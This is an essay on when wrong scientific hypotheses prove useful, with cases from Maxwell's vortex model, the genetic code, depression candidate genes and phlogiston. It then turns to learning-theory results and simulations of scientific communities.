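James Clerk Maxwell's model of the electromagnetic field was much further from the truth. In *On Physical Lines of Force* (1861–62) he pictured an ether full of tiny vortices, spinning around the lines of magnetic force. Neighbouring vortices spinning the same way would rub against each other, so Maxwell borrowed a solution from machinery, according to E. T. Whittaker's history (in the copy on Superphysics). Engineers put an idle wheel between two wheels to make them turn in the same direction, and Maxwell put a layer of small particles between the vortices. In his model, electric current was the movement of these particles and electric charge was their accumulation, according to *Maxwell*, an NYU lecture outline.

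Maxwell used the model to argue for a new law. André-Marie Ampère had found that an electric current produces a magnetic field around it. Maxwell added a second source, the displacement current, which exists wherever an electric field is changing. In modern notation,

∇ × H = J + ∂D/∂t

where H is the magnetic field, J is the ordinary current and ∂D/∂t is Maxwell's addition. In the model, an electric force pushes the idle wheels slightly out of place and strains the elastic vortices, and this small shift counts as a brief current.

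The new term means that a changing electric field produces a magnetic one even in empty space. Physicists already knew that a changing magnetic field produces an electric one, so the two fields can keep each other going as a wave. Maxwell calculated the speed of such waves and found that it agreed with the speed of light. In 1865 he gave the equations a more abstract justification that didn't rely on the vortices, and experimenters detected the waves in 1887.

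Historians disagree about whether the model led Maxwell to the new term. Siegel (2009), in *The elaboration of the molecular-vortex model*, writes that Maxwell never stopped believing the vortices were real, though he lost confidence in other parts of the model. Siegel also treats the model as an important part of the background to the displacement current. Chalmers (2001), in *Maxwell, Mechanism, and the Nature of Electricity*, argues that Maxwell succeeded despite his attempts to reduce electromagnetism to mechanics. By the end of the century, physicists had accepted that charge and the field are as basic as mass.

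Nappo (2021) offers a third reading in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*. In 1856 Maxwell described physical analogies as a way to arrange known results without adding anything to what experiments had proved. Five years later he used one to defend a new law. Siegel and others infer that he had changed his method. Nappo thinks he hadn't, because an analogy with a familiar subject can be a fairly strong argument about an unfamiliar one, even if it sometimes fails.

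Maxwell described the rolling contact between the idle wheels and vortices in his model as provisional and temporary, and said he was not proposing that it exists in nature. He expected it to help more than hinder readers who understood this. If Siegel is right, Maxwell believed in the vortices but used the idle wheels as a convenience.

Maxwell's vortex model is a difficult case for Wimsatt, who expects little from models whose main ingredients do not exist. He makes an exception for those that merely describe the data, but Maxwell had no data on displacement currents to describe. Chalmers's reading would remove the difficulty, but Siegel's seems the better account of how Maxwell got to the new term, since Maxwell derives it from the elasticity of the vortices in the 1861–62 paper. The model seems to have had the wrong ingredients but some of the right mathematical relations between them,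 and Wimsatt doesn't allow enough for that possibility.

Even so, the displacement current can be derived without vortices. Textbooks now introduce it with a capacitor, two metal plates separated by a gap. While the plates are charging, current flows in the wire but not across the gap, and Ampère's law gives two different answers for the magnetic field nearby, depending on whether one considers the wire or the gap. A displacement current in the gap removes the contradiction. The vortices may also be the source of an oversimplified treatment of charge inside materials that students still learn first (Eisenberg, 2026).

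### Two wrong genetic codes

DNA contains four kinds of base, A, C, G and T, and proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. In 1953, a few months after James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix, the cosmologist George Gamow suggested how the bases might determine the amino acids. The bases form diamond-shaped holes along the helix, and he proposed that each kind of hole fits one amino acid. Four bases surround each hole. Two are partners across the helix, either A with T or C with G. The other two can be any of ten combinations, if their order doesn't matter. That makes 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of hole, one for each amino acid.

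The diamond code, which Gamow published in 1954, was wrong in almost every detail. Crick and his colleague Sydney Brenner never thought it could work, according to Nautilus' *The Thrill of Defeat*, partly because Gamow had ignored DNA's direction. The code also made neighbouring amino acids share bases, so two in a row would depend on only four bases. Four bases can be arranged in 4⁴ = 256 ways, but 20 amino acids can form 20 × 20 = 400 neighbouring pairs, so at least 144 of those pairs should never occur. *Evolution and multilevel optimization of the genetic code* (2007) says that Crick's group could find no such restrictions in nature. In 1957 Brenner ruled out every code made of overlapping triplets.

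But Gamow had stated the problem in a way that let people work on it without knowing how a cell assembles proteins. He wrote to the chemist Linus Pauling that he was trying to work out how a long number in a four-digit system could determine a word in a 20-letter alphabet (Stegmann 2016, *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered*). Watson and Crick drew up the standard list of 20 amino acids in response to Gamow's manuscript. Gamow also founded the RNA Tie Club, a group of twenty researchers interested in the problem. Each member received a tie embroidered with the symbol of an amino acid, and the club never met, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*.

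Biologists might well have arrived at the question without Gamow. The biochemist Marshall Nirenberg said in his Nobel lecture that the idea of a simple code had arisen independently three times in the early 1950s. Alexander Dounce, for instance, proposed in 1952 that the order of the bases determines the order of the amino acids. Gamow's main contribution may have been to get Crick and his circle working on the question.

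If the triplets don't overlap, the cell has to start reading each one at the right letter, because ACGUCA could be read as ACG and UCA, or as part of a sequence in which CGU is a triplet. (RNA, which carries copies of the DNA, has U in place of T.) Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, a note for the RNA Tie Club, considered two solutions. Either the cell starts at one end and reads in order, or the code allows only one way to divide the letters. They had no evidence for or against the first idea, so they developed the second.

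Crick, Griffith and Orgel supposed that some triplets, called words, stand for an amino acid, that the rest are nonsense, and that a cell reading out of step would meet only nonsense. AAA can't be a word, because a cell could read it at several positions in AAAAAA. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 of the 64 triplets. If ACG is a word, then CGA and GAC must be nonsense, because both appear in ACGACG when it is read out of step. The 60 triplets form 20 such groups of three, and each group can contain at most one word. A code can therefore have at most 20 words, and they found a set of 20 that worked.

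Roth, in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, calls the comma-free code the most beautiful false theory in biochemistry. Crick and his colleagues were cautious about it in their 1957 note, *Codes Without Commas*. They opened with Francis Bacon's warning that nature is far subtler than argument, and ended by saying that the idea might conceivably matter to biology and "in any case it makes a nice problem".

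Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei disproved the comma-free code in 1961, although Nirenberg had not set out to test any code. Nirenberg (2004) recalls in *Deciphering the genetic code* that he wanted to know whether RNA or DNA directs the assembly of proteins. He and Matthaei used a bacterial extract that could make protein without living cells. They prepared 20 mixtures, each with a different amino acid made radioactive, and added an artificial RNA made entirely of U to each one. Only phenylalanine went into the protein, so UUU stood for phenylalanine, whereas the comma-free code had to treat it as nonsense. Nirenberg announced the result to about 35 people in Moscow, and Crick then arranged for him to repeat the talk at a large symposium.

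In his Nobel lecture in December 1962, published as *On the Genetic Code* (1963), Crick described this discovery as the breakthrough and listed comma-free codes among the proposals he could now reject with some confidence. He also had evidence from mutations in a virus that infects bacteria. One or two extra bases in a gene destroyed its function, but a suitable set of three restored some of it. We would expect this if the cell reads bases in threes from a fixed starting point, the solution he and his colleagues had set aside in 1956.

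A few theorists seem to have lost some time to the false comma-free code, but it seems to have delayed experimenters very little. Anyone who believed it had no reason to try an RNA made of a single base. Yet Mirko Beljansky spent a year in Severo Ochoa's laboratory in New York trying to make protein from an RNA consisting only of A, and Alfred Tissières tried the same thing in Watson's laboratory. According to Nirenberg, both missed the result because the protein, unlike most, did not settle out in the acid they used to collect it.

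### The candidate genes for depression

Before genome-wide testing became cheap, researchers looking for genes for a disorder usually had to guess which ones to test. For depression, the obvious candidates were genes that affect serotonin, because many antidepressants act on it. In *Influence of Life Stress on Depression* (2003), Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that, among 847 young adults in New Zealand, stressful events led to depression more often in those with a short version of the serotonin transporter gene. Hundreds of studies of this and other candidate genes followed, and many found an effect.

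Richard Border and colleagues tested these hypotheses in 2019, in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression Across Multiple Large Samples*. They chose 18 genes that earlier researchers had studied at least ten times each in connection with depression, registered their analyses in advance, and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. Across several definitions of depression, they found no clear effect of any candidate variant, either alone or in combination with childhood abuse, poverty or other hardships. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. Border and colleagues concluded that the earlier positive results were probably false positives.

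A rough calculation shows how so many studies could have gone wrong. Suppose a gene variant accounts for 0.1% of the variation in depression. A study of 300 people, using the conventional 5% significance threshold, has about a 9% chance of detecting it. If the variant does nothing, the study still has a 5% chance of a positive result, so a positive result is very weak evidence that the variant matters. A study of 62,138 people would almost certainly detect the effect. The small studies were far from severe tests in Mayo's sense. Researchers could also choose among several genes, hardships and measures of depression, which gave them many chances to find something publishable.

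One early warning came in 2009, when Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 14,250 participants. They found that stressful events predicted depression but the serotonin transporter gene did not, either alone or in combination with those events. Many researchers kept studying the proposed link between the gene and depression for another decade.

Geneticists learned very little about the causes of depression from the failure of the 18 candidate genes, since humans have about 20,000 genes and these 18 were no more closely linked to depression than the rest. The failure did help persuade geneticists to insist on much larger samples, though statisticians could have taught them that for much less money. That lesson was valuable, but it was about method, like the biochemists' lesson about rinsing off radioactive iodine.

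### Phlogiston and early chemistry

If wrong hypotheses can be useful, scientists may sometimes abandon one too soon. The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that chemists did this with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off. They held that a metal was a compound of phlogiston and an earthy powder called a calx, and that heating the metal drove the phlogiston out. Antoine Lavoisier replaced this with the theory that the metal takes in oxygen.

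The phlogiston theory had some successes. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley, who suspected that hydrogen was phlogiston or something close to it, heated the calx of lead in hydrogen. The hydrogen disappeared and the calx turned into metal, as he had expected. Lavoisier's side had a better explanation, that the hydrogen had removed oxygen from the calx to form water.

Chang thinks chemists should have kept phlogiston alongside Lavoisier's theory, because it dealt with questions that Lavoisier's theory neglected. It explained why metals resemble one another, since they were all thought to contain phlogiston. It also gave chemists a way to think about what later scientists called chemical energy, and about links between chemistry and electricity. Chemists now describe a metal that reacts with oxygen as losing electrons, which is a little like losing phlogiston. Keeping phlogiston might also have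 exposed Lavoisier's mistakes sooner, such as his belief that all acids contain oxygen.

Martin Kusch replies in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015) that Chang reduces a more complicated debate to a contest between two systems, and that chemists at the time had overwhelmingly good reasons to prefer Lavoisier's. For instance, the defenders of phlogiston could not agree on why metals gain weight when they supposedly lose phlogiston.

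Kusch's reply is a good defence of the chemists who accepted oxygen, but it doesn't show that it would have been wrong for a few of them to keep pursuing phlogiston. A bigger problem for Chang is that the benefits he claims for keeping phlogiston are hypothetical. A chemist of 1800 who kept it might have thought harder about electricity, or might have spent thirty years adjusting the weight of a substance that doesn't exist.

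Shimi's examples from astronomy and chemistry hold up in part. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, he wrote that Copernicus's system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. The Tufts University notes suggest that this is unfair to Copernicus. His mathematics was largely a translation of older models into Sun-centred form, so the two systems were about equally inaccurate. Copernicus is also an odd example of a mistake, because his central idea was true and his errors were in the details. He measured the planets' motions from the centre of the Earth's orbit instead of from the Sun, which made their north-south movements very hard to explain until Kepler corrected the error. The true part of his theory allowed astronomers to triangulate the planets' distances.

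Shimi's claim that chemists worked out molecular formulas by combining several incomplete approaches is better supported. In 1808 John Dalton assumed that water contained one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen because that was the simplest possibility. Joseph Gay-Lussac found that two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, and in 1811 Amedeo Avogadro reconciled the volumes with the atoms by assuming that hydrogen and oxygen molecules contain two atoms each. Most chemists did not adopt this idea until after 1860, in part because the leading theory of chemical bonding held that two atoms of the same element should repel each other. So Shimi's example includes wrong ideas that were useful and one that probably held chemists back for decades. His other chemical example, the theory of ions, also combined separate lines of work, on electrical conductivity, freezing points and osmotic pressure,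 but those were mostly sound measurements that needed a common explanation.

### What separated the useful errors from the costly one

The candidate-gene hypothesis was the most expensive mistake of the five, and also one of the more plausible at the start. Serotonin had an obvious connection with depression, whereas nobody had any independent reason to believe in Maxwell's idle wheels. So plausibility doesn't explain why some of the mistakes were more expensive than others. Neither does closeness to the truth, since Gamow's holes were as imaginary as Maxwell's vortices.

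The quality of the tests explains more. Brahe's data were accurate enough for Kepler to detect an error of 8 arcminutes, and a single experiment could show that UUU codes for an amino acid. The typical candidate-gene study could hardly distinguish a small effect from none. Scientists also learned from the useful failures where to look next. Kepler learned that the error was in the circular orbit or the equant, and Crick learned from Gamow's overlapping code to look for codes without overlap, whereas psychiatrists learned from Border's result only that they should look elsewhere.

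How far people relied on the hypothesis also mattered. Kepler trusted only the directions, Maxwell warned readers about the idle wheels, and Crick presented the comma-free code as a speculation. Psychiatric researchers treated the serotonin result as a finding and based further studies on it, much as doctors relied on the early rejection of bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Work on a wrong code took up a few theorists' spare time, while work on the candidate genes took up grants, careers and the time of many thousands of volunteers.

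### What remembered cases leave out

Five chosen examples can suggest these differences but can't establish how often wrong hypotheses pay off. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 wrong hypotheses and 10 of them lead to something important. If people remember all 10 and only two of the rest, 10 of the 12 they remember were productive, although the real rate was 1%. This is survivorship bias, and it affects most praise of error. For example, Scientific American's *In praise of scientific error* argues that scientists should embrace mistakes. It mentions Einstein's doubts about quantum mechanics, which led him to notice entanglement, but none of the doubts about the theory that produced nothing useful.

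A complete list of the attempts on one problem gives a fairer picture. Stegmann lists 16 coding schemes that scientists proposed between 1953 and 1958, most of them known only to specialists. All 16 were wrong, and nobody proposed the real code until experiments began to reveal it. The diamond code drew people to the question, and the comma-free code at least drew attention to the problem of where each triplet begins, so on a fairly generous count two of the 16 were productive. Crick reached much the same verdict in *George Gamow and the RNA Tie Club*, saying of incorrect theories that "a minority are" useful. Biologists did solve this problem, and a list from a field that got nowhere would presumably look worse.

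Accounts written in hindsight make the surviving cases look neater than they were. Kepler wrote the *Astronomia Nova* as if he were telling the story of his research, false starts included, and for a long time readers believed him. The historian James Voelkel studied the manuscripts and found that Kepler had reached his conclusions by a different path. Kepler certainly used the vicarious hypothesis, but a scientist who wants to persuade readers has reason to make each failure look like a step towards the answer. Later writers also identify the insight in an old theory by looking for whatever resembles the modern one. Chang's comparison of phlogiston with electrons is open to this objection.

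The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison, since nobody can rerun the 1860s without Maxwell's vortices. The best substitute is to look for other people who were close to the same discovery by a different route. For the genetic code, Dounce posed the question before Gamow, and two other laboratories had tried a version of Nirenberg's experiment, so removing any one person or mistake would probably have made little difference to the date of the discovery. In 1867 the Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz published a theory of light as electrical vibrations, with equations equivalent to Maxwell's but no mechanical ether. If Lorenz worked independently, as historians generally think, then the vortices brought the theory forward by about six years at most.

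## Mathematical models of a single learner who guesses wrong

Nobody can rerun the history of electromagnetism without Maxwell's vortices, but a mathematician can define a problem and compare every possible way of solving it. In some of these problems, a learner willing to propose a hypothesis she knows is false can guarantee an answer after far fewer wrong guesses than one who proposes only hypotheses that might be true, though the second learner may get lucky and finish first. The proofs depend on conditions that few sciences fully meet.

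### Correcting a guess in proportion

The oldest example is the rule of false position in arithmetic. The Rhind papyrus, an Egyptian collection of problems copied in about 1550 BC, includes the problem of finding a quantity that makes 15 when a quarter of itself is added. The solver first guesses 4, because it is easy to quarter. Four plus its quarter is 5, and the required total is three times as much, so the solver multiplies the guess by 3 to get 12.

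Nobody who guesses 4 expects it to be right. A guess of 100 would work just as well, since it gives 125, and 100 × 15/125 is also 12. The method works because the result is always 1.25 times the guess, so both are wrong by the same factor.

If the relation isn't proportional, one guess is not enough. Suppose that a quantity, its quarter and 3 more make 18. A guess of 4 gives a total of 8, and scaling the guess by 18/8 gives 9, which is wrong. A second guess of 8 gives a total of 13. The total is 10 short with the first guess and 5 short with the second, so adding 4 to the guess closed half the gap, and adding another 4 gives the answer, 12. On a curve, two guesses give only a closer estimate. For x² + x = 20, whose positive solution is 4, guesses of 3 and 5 give 12 and 30. A straight line between those two points gives an estimate of 3.89, and a line between the points on the curve at 3.89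 and 5 gives 3.99.

In some problems, a wrong guess doesn't show how to improve the next one. Someone who tries 4170 on a combination lock learns only that 4170 is wrong, even if the right number is 4171.

### Whether science corrects itself in this way

David Hartley, an eighteenth-century English physician, used statistics in his first publication to argue that inoculation against smallpox was worth the risk of death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley*. He thought scientists should treat their hypotheses much as the arithmetician treats her guess. In *Observations on Man* (1749), he advises inquirers to try every supposition that has some "appearance of probability" and work out what would follow from it. They should reject it at once if it doesn't roughly fit the facts, and otherwise keep adjusting it until it agrees with nature as nearly as possible.

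Hartley's reasons are mostly psychological. He thought people form hypotheses whether they mean to or not, and that those who never state them clearly become attached to a confused mixture. Someone who often refutes her own ideas has less trouble giving one up. She also gets better at inventing them, and notices phenomena and decisive experiments she would otherwise have missed. These are good reasons to state a hypothesis early, but they don't depend on the comparison with arithmetic.

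Hartley's comparison of the scientist to the arithmetician is weak. The arithmetician can start from 4 or 4,000, because she can use the size of her error to correct it. Hartley's scientist has to start from something plausible and discard it if it fails badly, so he evidently can't use a bad failure to work out what to try next. Another of Hartley's comparisons better describes Kepler's work on Mars. It likens science to finding the root of an equation by successive approximation, where each attempt starts from the last and gets closer to the truth.

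He did recommend starting from wrong hypotheses as an exercise. He considered his method "far too laborious and mortifying" for most inquirers, and suggested that the rest practise on settled theories, such as the circulation of the blood or the pressure of the air, by starting with a wrong supposition and seeing how the facts gradually force them to the right one. This is sensible advice for students, who can look up the answer if they get lost.

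The American philosopher C. S. Peirce made a grander claim, that the methods of science will correct their own errors if scientists keep using those methods. Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, placed this claim in a longer nineteenth-century tradition and distinguished a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, scientists have a method for replacing a failed theory with one closer to the truth. In the weak version, which Mayo (2005) quotes in a note to *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, they can only tell whether a proposed alternative is closer. False position meets the strong version, because it calculates the replacement from the failed guess. Laudan complained that Peirce had promised self-correction for science in general but argued for it only in a much easier case.

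The easier case is what Peirce called quantitative induction, such as estimating a proportion from a sample. Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, defends Peirce but reports that some critics think this is the only method anyone has proved to be self-correcting. A pollster who gets a misleading answer from 100 voters will almost certainly get a better one by asking 10,000. If the survey of Java's prisons had covered ten times as many prisoners, it would have measured the link between white rice and beriberi more precisely, but it would have given Eijkman no more reason to think of a missing nutrient.

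Mayo replies that correction, for Peirce, means finding out whether a hypothesis fits the facts only by luck. If it does, later severe tests will very probably expose it. For example, three independent trials of a useless drug, each at the 5% significance level, will all favour it only one time in 8,000. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that scientists can discover their mistakes. But it doesn't explain where a better hypothesis comes from, so Laudan's objection to the strong version stands.

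### Learning from counterexamples

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, the computer scientist Dana Angluin (1988) studied a kind of learning in which every wrong hypothesis is answered with a counterexample. The learner has to identify an unknown set. The learner proposes a set, and a teacher who knows the answer either confirms it or gives an item that belongs to one of the two sets but not the other. Angluin calls this an equivalence query. In her poker example, the unknown set is every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. A learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it has two or three cards of the same value. The teacher could reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand loses.

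The teacher may choose an unhelpful counterexample, so a good method has to work with any counterexample. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes. If a learner wrongly proposes box 1, the teacher may give box 1 itself as the counterexample, since it is in her guess but not in the answer. This rules out only one box, so if she keeps proposing single boxes, she may make 1,023 wrong guesses before she knows where the prize is. Angluin proves that no method can guarantee fewer wrong guesses if every proposal has to be one that might be true.

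The learner could instead propose that none of the boxes contains the prize, which she knows is false. The only counterexample is the box with the prize, so the teacher has to reveal the answer. Angluin (1990) points out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that allowing this one extra hypothesis removes the difficulty. The learner makes one wrong guess instead of as many as 1,023. This proves that, at least in a game with these rules, a learner can find the answer sooner by proposing a hypothesis she already believes is false.

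Angluin also considers teachers who answer only yes or no. If the learner guesses "none of them", already knowing that this is wrong, she learns nothing from the "no", whereas a "no" to "box 1" at least rules out a box. She can learn from a guess she is certain is wrong only if the reply contains more than yes or no, as it does in Wordle.

The teacher also does all the searching. If the learner had to find the counterexample herself by opening boxes, she would open about 512 on average, the same number as without a hypothesis. Although her false proposal reduces the number of guesses she needs, it saves work only if someone else can find counterexamples with less effort than she can.

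### Halving the possibilities

"None of them" is certainly false, but it is right about 1,023 of the 1,024 boxes. Angluin describes a general strategy for producing such hypotheses and credits the underlying result to earlier work by Barzdin and Freivald. The learner keeps a list of all the hypotheses that fit what she has seen so far, and proposes the set of cases that a majority of them include. Any counterexample is a case that at least half the hypotheses on the list got wrong, so she can cross those off.

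Computer scientists call this the halving algorithm. Starting from N hypotheses, it makes at most log₂(N) mistakes. A list of 1,024 hypotheses shrinks to at most 512 after one mistake, at most 256 after two, and one after no more than ten. Starting from a million, the algorithm makes no more than 20 mistakes.

In the box example, the majority vote on each box is "empty", so the learner guesses "none of them". The learner then needs only one mistake, far fewer than the bound of ten. If there are just ten boxes but any number of them may contain prizes, there are again 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, but the learner may need all ten mistakes because the teacher can reveal one prize at a time.

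The learner rarely has to write out the whole list. Angluin gives a shortcut for rules made up of requirements. Suppose whether a seed germinates may depend on light or dark, warm or cold, and wet or dry. The learner starts by supposing that it needs all six conditions at once, which is impossible. If the teacher shows her a seed that has germinated in a light, warm, wet place, she crosses off dark, cold and dry. If the next one has germinated in a dark, warm, wet place, she crosses off light and now thinks that the seed needs warmth and water. With ten such factors there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules, since the seed may need either side of each factor or neither, but the learner finds the right one after at most 11 counterexamples. Although her first hypothesis was impossible, it meets Wimsatt's condition that researchers can trace a failure to a particular part, because each part was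 a separate requirement that a single seed could remove.

Nick Littlestone, another computer scientist, studied learners who make predictions. In his mistake-bound model, the learner sees a case, predicts the answer and then finds out what it was. The bound is the largest number of mistakes she can make, whatever cases come up and in whatever order. For example, if one of 1,024 weather forecasters is always right, someone who follows the majority of those with a perfect record so far will make at most ten mistakes, however long she continues. Angluin notes that Littlestone found ways to convert a method for one model into a method for the other. A learner who predicts from her current hypothesis can treat each mistake as a counterexample to it.

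Littlestone's model gives little support to the advice to make more mistakes, because the best method in it is the one that makes the fewest. The halving learner does well because each of her mistakes eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, and she would gain nothing by making extra ones.

Angluin's 1990 paper shows that counterexamples can also be nearly useless. For some richer kinds of rule, including the grammars used to describe programming languages, the teacher can keep choosing counterexamples that almost every remaining hypothesis already agreed with, so each one rules out only a tiny fraction of the list. The majority vote would still work in principle, but the hypothesis it produces is too long to write down. As a result, no method that relies only on proposing hypotheses is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time. For one of these kinds of rule, the finite-state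 machine, Angluin had already found a fast method for a learner who can also ask about individual cases she chooses. In science, this would mean running more experiments as well as proposing more theories.

### Changing one's mind as little as possible

A result by the philosopher Kevin Kelly supports the opposite conclusion. Kelly studied learners who receive a stream of evidence and must eventually settle on the truth, and counted how often they retract an answer. Suppose astronomers want to know how many moons a planet has. The number is finite, but a faint moon may go unnoticed for any length of time. A cautious astronomer always gives the number seen so far. If there are three moons, she answers 0, 1, 2 and then 3, so she retracts three answers.

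A bolder astronomer starts at zero, sees one moon and announces three. If no others appear for long enough, he has to go back to one, or he would be wrong forever about a planet with only one moon. If a second moon then appears, and later a third, he will have said 0, 3, 1, 2 and 3, retracting his answer four times. Kelly proved that a method that guesses beyond the evidence in this way always risks at least one more retraction than necessary. He used this to justify Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

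Kelly's result concerns the worst case, and a bold astronomer may be lucky. It also doesn't contradict Angluin's result. In her model, the learner's proposal determines what the teacher can say, so a false proposal can draw out useful information. In Kelly's, the moons appear or fail to appear whatever the astronomer announces, so a wrong answer yields no new information. Kelly also counts only the answers a learner puts forward as true. An astronomer could announce one moon and still look for a third, which would be pursuing a hypothesis without accepting it.

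### How far research resembles these problems

The halving algorithm needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. By the time scientists have such a list, they have often done the hardest part of the work. Suppose a biologist in the 1950s had known that each of the 64 triplets in the genetic code stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". There are 21⁶⁴ possible codes, a number with 85 digits, yet the algorithm would have found the right one after at most 281 mistakes. But biologists did not know this, and the schemes they proposed differed over whether triplets overlap and whether some are nonsense. If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, the algorithm can still eliminate all but one hypothesis and return it without further testing.

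The counterexamples also have to be correct. If each one is 90% reliable and the learner needs ten, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are right, and a single false one can permanently remove the true hypothesis. Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth later addressed this by halving a hypothesis's voting weight when it errs instead of removing it. The learner then makes at most about 2.4 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes, where m is the number made by the best hypothesis. If the best of 1,024 hypotheses appears to be wrong 20 times, the limit rises from ten mistakes to 72. This guarantee is still useful, but it requires a long run of cases with feedback on each.

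Even an expert may be unable to say whether a general hypothesis is exactly right, so Angluin suggests replacing the all-knowing teacher with random checks. These find common errors reasonably well, since a hypothesis that is wrong about 5% of cases has only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 checks. They are poor at finding rare exceptions. If the hypothesis "none of them" is wrong about just one of the 1,024 boxes, it will survive a check of 100 boxes chosen at random about 90% of the time.

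Some work comes fairly close to Angluin's model. Mathematicians can often check a counterexample in minutes, however long it took to find. Angluin mentions a debugging system by Ehud Shapiro that questions the programmer to locate the faulty part of a program. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's habit of proposing an algorithm and then looking for a story in which it fails also resembles an equivalence query, though he has no guarantee of finding one. Medical researchers are much worse off, since one counterexample may take a five-year trial.

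All these bounds also count every mistake equally. A beginner who learns to identify mushrooms by the halving algorithm might make no more than ten mistakes. That is excellent if she is labelling photographs, but if she is choosing mushrooms to eat, the first mistake could kill her. Peirce recognised a crude kind of induction in which people adopt a claim simply because they have no evidence against it. Mayo remarks that such a claim, if false, may still correct itself, "but with a bang".

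## Simulated scientific communities and the value of disagreement

The learners in these proofs work alone, but scientists work in groups, and a group can pursue several hypotheses at once if its members disagree about which is best. Economists and philosophers study such groups with agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simple agents choose what to try, see the results and revise their beliefs. Much of the philosophical work follows Kevin Zollman of Carnegie Mellon University. Zollman (2025) describes the subject, network epistemology, as the study of how the structure of a social network affects which beliefs people acquire, pass on and give up.

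Most of these models treat research as a choice between two slot machines that pay out at different rates. A gambler can learn about a machine only by playing it or watching someone else play. Doctors choosing between two treatments are in a similar position. Unlike evidence about the moons in Kelly's example, evidence about a method arrives only if somebody uses it.

Dropping a good method is therefore harder to recover from than keeping a bad one. A doctor who sticks with a useless drug will keep seeing it fail and probably give it up. But if she abandons a good drug because it happens to fail in her first few patients, she stops collecting the evidence that could change her mind.

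### Five researchers and a new method

In a made-up example, an old method works half the time, and everyone knows it. A new method works 60% of the time, but nobody knows that yet. Five researchers each try the new method three times. They start by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so the correct estimate after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). They drop the new method if their estimate falls below one half.

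If the five researchers pool their results, they have 15 trials, and they drop the new method if it has worked seven times or fewer. There is about a 21% chance that this happens, in which case all five return to the old method and nobody finds out that they were wrong. If each researcher sees only her own three trials, she drops the new method if it has worked at most once. The chance of this is about 35%, and the chance that all five do so is 0.352⁵, or about 0.5%.

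| | Results pooled | Results kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| New method works 60% of the time: chance that all five drop it | 21% | 0.5% |
| Average number who keep using it | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| New method works 40% of the time: chance that all five drop it | 79% | 11% |
| Average number who keep using it | 1.1 | 1.8 |

When researchers pool their results, an average of 3.9 out of five end up with the better method, compared with 3.2 when they keep their results separate. But when they keep them separate, at least one researcher almost always continues with the new method, and that researcher's later results can bring the others back to it if they eventually hear about them. The drawback, shown in the lower half of the table, is that if the new method is actually worse, there is an 89% chance that at least one isolated researcher keeps using it.

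### Zollman's model

Zollman (2007) found the same effect in simulations. In some circumstances, a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it takes longer to reach the right answer. He published a more sophisticated version in 2010, which works as follows:

1. One method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of both.
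2. In every round, she makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method she currently thinks is better.
3. She updates her opinions using her own results and those of the scientists she is in touch with.
4. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether every scientist is using the better method.

A scientist's opinion of a method consists of two numbers, α and β, which act like successes and failures she has already seen. Her estimate of its success rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n more attempts, it becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n). Suppose she initially estimates 25% for a method that works 80% of the time, and correctly estimates 75% for another. She chooses the second method, gets the results she expected, and never discovers that the first is better.

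Zollman compared three patterns of communication. In a ring, each scientist hears from two neighbours. In a wheel, one scientist at the centre also exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. The ring was the most reliable and the complete network was the least reliable, because an unlucky run of results in a complete network reaches the whole group at once.

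He then made the scientists more stubborn by giving their initial opinions more weight. For example, two scientists might both think a method works half the time and then see it succeed 8 times in 12. If the first scientist's opinion has the weight of 8 earlier trials, her estimate rises to 60%, while a colleague whose opinion has the weight of 88 trials raises his only to 52%. When Zollman gave the initial opinions enough weight, the complete network became the most reliable of the three. The scientists no longer gave up too quickly, and they needed all the data they could get to change their minds. Even Karl Popper had suggested something similar when he wrote that progress requires a limited amount of dogmatism.

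In Zollman's simulations, stubborn scientists who shared results only with their neighbors in a ring did badly, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity: it should keep rival methods alive long enough to test them properly, then settle on one. Either stubbornness or poor communication can maintain this diversity, but together they can keep the community from settling.

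### Did one study hold back ulcer research?

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. Šešelja and Straßer write in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that many histories describe a first phase, in which researchers investigated acid and bacteria in parallel, that ended with a large study in 1954. In that study, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined the stomachs of more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria, but he used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well.

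Doctors kept treating ulcers as an acid problem until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified *Helicobacter pylori* around 1980. Few colleagues believed them at first, so Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill, and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005. In Zollman's view, every scientist had behaved reasonably, but the field lost about 30 years because Palmer's study was too widely read.

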